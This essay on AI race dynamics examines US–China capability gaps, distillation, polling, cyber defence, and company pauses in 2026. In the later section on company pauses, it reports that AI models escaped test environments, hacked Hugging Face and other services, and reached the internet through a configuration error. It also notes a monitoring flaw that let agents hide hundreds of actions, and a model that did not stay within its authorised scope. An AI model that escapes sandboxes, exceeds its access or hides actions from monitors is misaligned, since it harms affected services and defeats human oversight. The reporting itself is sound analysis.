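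TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, more likely. The American team had created a security dilemma by trying to slow only its rival.

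TIME attributes the race to the teams' belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain enormous power, and to their fear of what the rival would do with it. This is the second premise, that falling behind is very harmful. But this is the reporter's explanation, and players who are told they are in a race for AGI may take that premise from the game itself.

Two exercises run by the AI Futures Project suggest it matters which country wants to slow down. In one, which resembled the project's Plan A, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and by one player's account the humans won easily. In the other, the worried and competent government was China's, which considered American dominance as unacceptable as extinction, and the AIs won easily. The same player thought China had much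 less leverage than the United States.

The organisers assigned these attitudes in advance, so the exercises cannot show whether a government would come to hold them. They do illustrate that a follower that wants a pause has little to offer a leader that does not, whereas a leader that wants one can at least stop its own programme and put pressure on others. The two-player tables hide this difference. Two sessions are too few to show that the outcome depended on it rather than on who was playing.

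A crisis game could provide better evidence about refusals. Halfway through, the organisers would offer both teams the same verified slowdown, and each team would write down its answer and main reason before hearing the other's. The organisers could tell some teams that they could restart their programmes within a month and others that it would take a year. If the teams that could restart sooner accepted more often, that would support the claim that preparedness makes restraint easier. Each team would make only one decision per session, so it would take dozens of sessions to be confident of the answer.

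### What language models choose

Officials may increasingly consult language models about such decisions, so it is useful to know what the models would recommend. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios based on simple games. GPT-5.1, one of the 15, wrote the scenarios from a list of AI risks. On average, the models chose the option that was best for both sides together in 61% of scenarios. The figure was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in stag hunts.

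In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude chose restraint in 98% of cases and Grok in 2%. The advice a government gets could therefore depend on which company's model it uses.

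Wording also had a large effect. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish option in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Adding a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points. Promises sometimes did harm. In games of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, a message that the other side would swerve encouraged models to go straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 26%.

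This is evidence about how models respond to written scenarios, not about how people or governments would choose. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Whether the public would slow down if China did not

In the most widely quoted poll on slowing AI, 64% of Americans rejected developing superhuman AI under present conditions. That figure combines people who wanted no such AI until it was proven safe and controllable with people who wanted it never to be developed. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and published the result alongside its call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

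Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this figure. But that poll appears to have been about whether AI threatens humanity, and 61% of respondents said it did. A person can believe this and still want the United States to build superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues also report that about 60% of Americans supported the six-month pause that the institute proposed in 2023. The two results do not show that support has grown, since a short pause and an open-ended ban are different policies.

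The 64% figure doesn't show what respondents think should happen if China carries on. Critics of the proposal immediately raised that possibility. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, and argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Respondents who had just heard this argument might have answered the poll differently.

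Some polls come closer to testing this. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, surveyed Americans. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. About four in five also thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, so most Americans wanted both safety rules and the lead. The support for safety rules is more convincing because the project had no obvious interest in finding it, but keeping such rules is a much milder policy than stopping development.

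The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, named China in a June 2024 poll of American voters. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI, through safety restrictions and strict testing requirements. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

| Poll | Cautious option | Support | How a rival appears |
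|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | 64% | Not mentioned |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | Only in a separate question about staying ahead |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Use America's lead to prevent any country from building powerful AI | 50% | China, as the country to outpace in the other option |

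The difference between 64% and 50% support cannot be attributed to naming China alone, because the polls also differ in date, sponsor, sample and wording. The cautious option in the 2024 poll also assumed that the United States could restrain everybody else. None of these polls asked respondents to choose between slowing down alone and racing a China that does not slow down, so they cannot show how much support would remain if that were the choice.

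Evidence from other countries has the same gap. In January 2025, a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60% of British adults would support a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. Britain is not one of the two leaders, so its people would have less of a lead to lose from a ban. Pollsters have more often asked people in China what they expect from AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. This suggests a slowdown would be less popular in China, but somebody who likes AI products could still support limits on the most dangerous systems.

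A clean test would divide respondents at random and give each group a different version of one question. They would say whether they supported slowing the development of the most powerful AI in the United States:

- with no mention of other countries
- if China did the same and inspectors could check
- if China promised to do the same but nobody could check
- even if China continued at full speed
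- even if China continued, while the United States kept improving its defences and stayed ready to restart

Comparing the question that mentions no other country with the one in which China continues would show how much support depends on ignoring the rival. Comparing the two questions about a Chinese promise would show how much verification adds to support. The last question would show whether some people who object to slowing down alone would accept it if the country also stayed prepared. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 64% to 54%, a pollster would need about 375 people for each version, or fewer than 1,900 in all, which is slightly fewer than the Future of Life Institute surveyed.

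Even if a survey gave a clear result, respondents may not hold their opinions firmly. They give up nothing by supporting a pause, and their answers could change quickly after an AI disaster or news that China had taken the lead. Pollsters could test how firm these opinions are by repeating the question after telling people that a pause might mean fewer jobs, slower medical progress or a weaker military. They could also ask the same questions in China with the two countries swapped, although people there may be reluctant to contradict their government's policy to a stranger.

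## Measurements of the AI lead and of cyber defence

People who say that the United States cannot slow down because China would not are guessing how quickly China would catch up. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). But if Chinese companies' progress depends partly on American models, an American slowdown would also slow China. Researchers have measured the lead and made rough estimates of this dependence. They have also tested how good AI is at finding and exploiting flaws in software, which affects how long defenders could manage with the models they already have.

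### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, the highest-scoring model has always been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

These figures use models' release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, therefore added about two months to the American lead in its December 2026 analysis of the effects of an American slowdown.

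Other measurements suggest that the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied the cyber skills of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NDTV reports that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's result does not show that China was catching up in other areas, but Epoch AI, using its general index, also found an average gap of only four months between open and closed models in early 2026.

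A lead measured in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays about the same. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index and the leading Chinese models scored about 145. In early 2026, the average gap between open and closed models was almost as large, at eight points. A gap of that size equalled fewer months than before because the leaders were improving faster.

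Stanford University's AI Index put the performance difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). That figure matches the difference between two scores on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The American model scored 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464. Arena's scale has no meaningful zero, so a percentage difference between scores is not very informative. A 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Voters preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller version, GPT-5 mini, by about the same margin, so such votes can fail to reflect large differences on harder tasks.

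The case that China could catch up quickly looked strongest in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, on the 35 tests Moonshot chose and published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) argued that even if American companies pulled ahead again, China had shown that it could close the gap quickly.

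American companies pulled ahead again. In November, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, another combined measure, and the best Chinese model scored 47, although a change in the index's tests accounts for some of the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports these scores and an estimate that a gap of three to six months could grow to nine. Six or seven months is a reasonable middle estimate of the lead, but the figure can change by several months within a year.

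### How much China gains from American models

The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated from how capability has grown with compute that this advantage alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead.

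IFP attributes most of the difference between 13 months and the actual lead to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. American companies now improve their models largely by setting them problems and letting them search for solutions, which takes a lot of compute. A follower can collect the solutions and train on those. In one study cited in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples produced by the company's most powerful model. IFP estimates that distillation shortens the American lead by about 6.5 months, as much as if Chinese companies had four times the compute.

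Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates rely on experiments in which researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. The savings in those experiments were several-fold on one test and more than a hundredfold on another. Epoch calls its evidence patchy.

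Diffusion also reduces what followers need to spend. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training of the models it released and the rest to experiments and other preparation. A follower that knows which experiments succeeded can skip many that failed. According to ChinaTalk, a company that waits a few months can also buy the same training data and practice problems for much less. But copying has not removed the need for research. MiniMax and Zhipu, two smaller Chinese companies, still use more compute for experiments than for final training.

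Some researchers think the role of distillation is exaggerated. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that it helps but argues that Chinese progress would continue without it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what three Chinese companies had used Claude for and judged the effect "very mixed". Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of design changes. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* points out that large technology groups can train on data from their other businesses, so losing access to American models would hurt them less than it would hurt start-ups.

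The autumn of 2026 provided an imperfect test. OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to hide their models' full reasoning and block suspected copying, and Anthropic estimated that this had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. In November, sources told Reuters that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had missed the planned date for its next flagship model, partly because the new safeguards were working. The Business Times carried the report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which also says that Moonshot expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it lost all its overseas compute.

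Followers that depended on diffusion would slow down in this way. But the sources were anonymous, and the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres in the same month. Kyle Chan, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects obstacles to distillation to delay updates of existing models soon, and limits on compute to delay the training of new ones. Zhipu also released a smaller model that November and said it matched models about three to four times its size, so its development work had not stopped.

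### How long the lead would last

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. This holds if the follower keeps gaining as much from copying the leader as before. But the follower has less to copy when the leader slows down, and nothing to copy once it has caught up.

IFP's figures imply that if the United States stopped completely, China would catch up in roughly 6.5 to 13 months. It would take 6.5 months if copying were still worth 6.5 months right up to the end, and about 13 months if copying were worth nothing by then and China had to rely on its own compute. Gan's assumption that a follower six months behind would need 12 months falls within this range.

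| Speed of American progress | China draws level if copying keeps its full value | China draws level if copying loses all its value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Half speed | 13 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 26 months | 52 months |

In every row, the United States gives up between 6.5 and 13 months of progress before China catches up. The calculation assumes that Chinese compute and methods keep improving at the usual rate. The times would be longer if Chinese researchers also relied on American discoveries to improve their methods, and shorter if Chinese compute increased by a large amount.

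Blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead but also make China's progress more independent. With no copying at all, China would be 13 months behind, so it would catch up 13 months after a complete American stop. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying could close a gap but would rarely let the company overtake its rivals. If blocking forced other Chinese companies to make the same choice, an American slowdown several years later might do less to slow them.

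### Limits on compute and on automated research

ChinaTalk examined two forms of slowdown in detail. In one, the government restricts what companies use to develop AI, such as compute. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its lead over a rival with very little compute. By IFP's figures, halving American compute would reduce the compute advantage from 16 times to eight times and shorten the lead by 3.25 months.

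The remaining lead again depends on copying. It could recover a fixed share of the gap, about half, or a fixed 6.5 months.

| Compute American companies keep | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers half the gap | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

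The middle estimate is probably closer to the truth for small gaps, for the reason built into Gan's model of diffusion. On that estimate, even a three-quarters cut would leave a lead of a few months. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under restrictions of this kind, but probably not all of it.

The lead gained from each doubling of compute is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. At that rate, halving compute would shorten the lead by about four to seven months, although the full sixteenfold advantage would also be worth more, between 14 and 29 months. These figures apply to a single cut, after which compute grows at its former rate. If the government instead capped compute permanently, each further doubling of Chinese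 compute would shorten the lead by another 3.25 months.

The loss from limiting the use of AI to automate AI research is harder to estimate, because most of it lies in the future. Epoch thought in April 2026 that companies gained a noticeable but not decisive advantage from having their best models help with research, and expected the advantage to grow within a few years. How much the leader would lose from a limit also depends on whether the follower could automate its own research. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States in the AI skill this requires, which is writing and testing software autonomously. A follower can keep improving its models' programming by learning from the leader's models even if their reasoning is hidden, because customers still see the code they write and many of the steps they take, and can test whether the code works. If only the leader accepted the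 limit, it would give up automated research at about the time the follower became able to use it.

### Longer delays before release

In ChinaTalk's other case, companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model back for longer while they test it. If American companies waited another six months to release their models, Chinese companies would go about six months without new American models to learn from.

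Suppose an American company finishes a model in month 0 and releases it in month 2, and a Chinese company matches it in month 8.5. If the American company delayed the release by another six months, to month 8, a Chinese company that needed the released model would have to rely on its own compute instead, and would match the model in about month 13.

| | Now | Extra delay, Chinese company needs the released model | Extra delay, Chinese company does not need it |
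|---|---|---|---|
| American release | Month 2 | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Chinese model matches it | Month 8.5 | Month 13 | Month 8.5 |
| Lead by release dates | 6.5 months | 5 months | 0.5 months |
| Lead in capability | 8.5 months | 13 months | 8.5 months |

The lead in capability never falls below its present level, so ChinaTalk is right that delays would probably preserve it and might widen it. But the lead would appear to shrink, perhaps to two weeks, if measured by release dates. A government could therefore abandon a harmless policy because public measurements made it look disastrous.

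The American companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of these would go to Chinese competitors. Longer delays before release also do less for safety than slower development does. They give companies time to test a model before the public can use it, but capabilities keep growing inside the company, along with any danger from using the model there.

### What could keep China moving

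Theft would undermine these estimates more than anything else. ChinaTalk points out that spies can take a company's research secrets or the model itself. A company that stole a finished model would not need months of training to match it. A pause would also make the theft more valuable, because the stolen model would remain equal to the best for as long as the pause lasted. Withholding models from release does not help if thieves can copy them from the company's computers.

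In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at GovAI, concludes that several of China's other supposed advantages would not matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. China trains many excellent researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China also has large stores of data, but not in a form that helps much with the later stages of training, which now produce most of the improvement.

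This is convincing for a slowdown of a year or two. Over a longer period, China could build more of its own chips, and cheap electricity would then matter more. There is little sign of this happening quickly. An analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) projects that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are catching up in their specifications, but that manufacturing limits and unreliable software hold them back. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

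China could also make better use of its chips by concentrating them in one project. American and Chinese compute is divided among many companies, and a project's strength depends on how much it can gather. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* accepts that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its compute better than the United States did. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips for one leading project, rather than as many as America has in total, though it expects that number to grow steeply by 2030. By IFP's conversion, a merger that gave one Chinese project four times the compute of today's leading companies would gain it 6.5 months, which is the whole measured lead. An American slowdown might tempt the Chinese government to attempt such a merger.

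Such a project might not publish its models. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are already moving towards keeping their best models private. If they also began to hold back finished models, release dates would overstate the American lead, and a government tracking those dates would notice a breakout late.

Anthropic thinks stricter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It sells models in competition with Chinese companies, so it would benefit from the controls it recommends. By IFP's conversion, a 12-month lead would need about 13 times China's compute and a 24-month lead about 170 times, even with no copying. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up AI research, which could lengthen the lead, but nobody has measured that effect well enough to rely on it.

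Even a larger lead might not settle the argument. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

### How quickly attackers gain new abilities

In computer security, criminals as well as governments can follow the leading developers, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that these models trail the leading ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a new ability takes about that long to reach people whom no agreement covers.

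At the end of 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks 55% to 71% as long. The recent rate may be faster, since the estimate predates Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find and combine software flaws without human help.

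AISI warned that open models with advanced cyber skills could let attackers exploit flaws before organisations fix them, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*. One of the Chinese models AISI tested, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was also cheaper to run than its American counterparts, so an attacker could afford to use it more often.

### What early access has done for defenders

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. OpenAI's Daybreak also gives defenders early access. The clearest reported result comes from the makers of the Firefox web browser, who, according to Anthropic, fixed almost 20 times as many security flaws in one month with Mythos Preview as in an average month of 2025.

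Anthropic has an interest in publicising this figure. The number of repairs also does not measure how many attacks they prevented, since some of the flaws may have been minor or very hard to exploit. Firefox has a skilled security team and updates itself on most users' computers, while a hospital that runs old equipment may wait months for a repair or never get one.

Defenders had already made progress with models weaker than those of 2026. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition held by the American defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but the systems also found 18 real flaws and wrote repairs for 11 of them.

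### Whether defence needs ever stronger models

An agreement could stop the development of stronger models while permitting the use of existing ones for defence. Under a freeze, defenders could keep searching their software for vulnerabilities with the best model available. They might search more of it than before, because companies could lend them chips that would otherwise have trained the next model. The third premise of the case against slowing down, that preparedness requires the work an agreement limits, is therefore false for much of cyber defence, at least for a time.

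Defenders' progress in that time depends on how fast they fix the flaws they find. Suppose the frozen model can find a certain number of flaws, and an organisation fixes a constant share of the remaining ones each month. The table shows how many are left when attackers get an equally strong model. The first two columns use the ends of AISI's range, and the third uses the 13 months that China might need with its own compute.

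| Share fixed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Left after 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 25% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% | 5% |
| 40% | 13% | 3% | Under 1% |

Doubling the rate of repair from 10% to 20% a month helps slightly more than lengthening the lead from seven months to 13. Continued AI progress can make things worse for organisations that are slow to repair flaws. Each stronger model would find flaws that the last one missed, and attackers would have a copy a few months later, when most of the new flaws were still unrepaired. A freeze would give these organisations time to repair the known flaws before a new model found more.

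Organisations that fix software flaws quickly lose more from a freeze. A team like the one behind Firefox could fix most of the flaws a new model found before attackers caught up, so it would benefit from getting a stronger model soon. The balance between attack and defence, which Jervis thought so important, therefore differs between organisations that use the same AI, and attackers do best against those that install fixes slowly.

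A freeze stops protecting anyone once a follower builds a better model than the frozen one. Attackers could then find flaws that defenders had no way to look for. If only the United States froze, a follower could overtake it some time after 6.5 to 13 months by the general estimates, and perhaps sooner in cyber, since writing software is one of China's strongest areas. Different models also find different flaws, so even a weaker model might find one that the frozen model had missed. A country that planned to freeze alone for longer than its lead would have to be ready to resume before the follower overtook it.

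Delaying releases might give defenders more time than a freeze would. If defenders received each model six months before the public did, and open-weight copies followed four to seven months after release, they would have 10 to 13 months to make repairs. They would have less time if other developers matched the model's capabilities sooner on their own. Whoever chose which organisations got early access would also decide who was protected, because an organisation without it would benefit only from repairs that others made to the software it used.

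China's government is the most likely to be left out, and it may see early access for American defenders as an American weapon. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who, after Mythos Preview appeared, compared China to an army still sharpening its swords while its enemy had "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The analyst could see that the United States had the model, but not that the programme he was responding to had been using it to fix web browsers. Many of the repairs also protect Chinese users of the same software. But Anthropic itself warns that if a Chinese company had obtained such a model first, it could have helped its government break into American infrastructure.

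## What AI companies and governments have done since 2023

Actions that require a sacrifice, such as losing time by pausing a model's training or revenue by forbidding a sale, are better evidence of what companies and governments want and fear than essays and speeches. A chief executive gives up nothing by calling for slower AI development. Most restraint that required a sacrifice since 2023 came in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had attacked other companies' computers.

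### The letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for a government moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. No leading company announced that it would take part. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter, but he had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in March. He may have wanted a joint pause but expected it to fail, or he may have wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up.

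A month before the letter, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever, because the benefits would be so great. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, its chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in May 2023 that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew, and they wanted an international body to inspect systems and test compliance. They wrote that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. This resembles the fourth premise of the case against slowing down, that nobody could detect and respond to a violation in time.

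In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives another reason for rejecting the 2023 proposal. He writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote this more than three years later, while explaining why he now favoured slowing down, so it is only moderate evidence of what he thought in 2023. But if he did think so then, he had a reason to keep going that did not depend on foreign or domestic rivals.

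### Promises that depend on competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to drop its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every company adopted this policy, none would pause unless it was well ahead of the others.

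In June, Anthropic suggested what it called "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company pointed to the agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Anthropic's conditions were that the leading laboratories take part and that they have a credible way to show they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes the proposal as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one competitor would always refuse.

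The French and Italian promises to limit working hours had the same weakness. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and feared doing so alone would set these conditions too, so a conditional promise is little evidence of a company's motives until its competitors accept.

In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies made a similar appeal in a letter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and lists the letter among the forerunners of OpenAI's November proposal. OpenAI first paused training a few weeks after the letter, but gave a different reason for the pause.

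### What OpenAI stopped

That July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, remained on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI said that many workloads involving Astra, then its most advanced unreleased model, would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard, and that safety work would go first. Brockman said the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

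OpenAI's researchers kept working during the pause. According to company figures that Fortune reported in September, the number of experiments per researcher peaked in mid-August, at about the time of the pause, and was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The figure does not measure the size of the experiments, so OpenAI could still have halted its largest runs. But a company that continues its smaller experiments keeps much of its ability to catch up afterwards.

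In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then made repairs and told the makers of the affected software. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is a good answer to Amodei's question about what anyone would do with the extra time, at least for a pause of days or weeks with a definite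 list of repairs.

OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume, and outsiders could check only part of the work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

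OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

### What Anthropic stopped

Some of Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during cyber tests. The company then halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

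Anthropic later made its best-known delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its general abilities from large amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no security incident caused it. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

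Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from teams such as reinforcement learning and pretraining to safety and related work, and was transferring more than 100 others. The company began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Its engineers dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei admits that it will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

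| Company and date in 2026 | What it stopped or delayed | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Mythos | Cyber risk | About four months |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber tests, some riskier training | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs |
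| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Alignment and protection against theft | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of some newer models | Better detection of misuse | No set date |

Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents. Anthropic's longest delays did not follow incidents of its own, but Amodei wrote in September that the attack on Hugging Face was one of two things that convinced him to slow down. Incidents therefore seem to have influenced even Anthropic, which did not cause the worst of them. The pauses were also short, since six weeks is less than a quarter of the time the 2023 letter asked every company to pause.

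Anthropic controls the evidence for its own delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. But the company had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. It described a postponement of "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, and listed slower capability gains among the risks to investors. Because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

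### Amodei's case for pacing and against a pause

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He was worried about the Hugging Face attack, and also that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He thought a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He defines pacing as letting training continue while giving companies enough time to align and protect their models, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they have.

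He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

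Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. That is longer than the measured American lead over China, so gaining that time would probably require China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips. Amodei wants the United States to pursue both, by negotiating with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

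In the sequel, published on 30 November, he explains why he will not go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons:

- authoritarian states must not build AI first
- AI has great benefits
- it is possible to build AI safely, and Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise

Only the first of these three arguments is about preparedness. The other two would still apply if China offered to stop. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that he would not. If that is right, Amodei would refuse an indefinite pause even without the Chinese threat, though the threat gives him a further reason to refuse.

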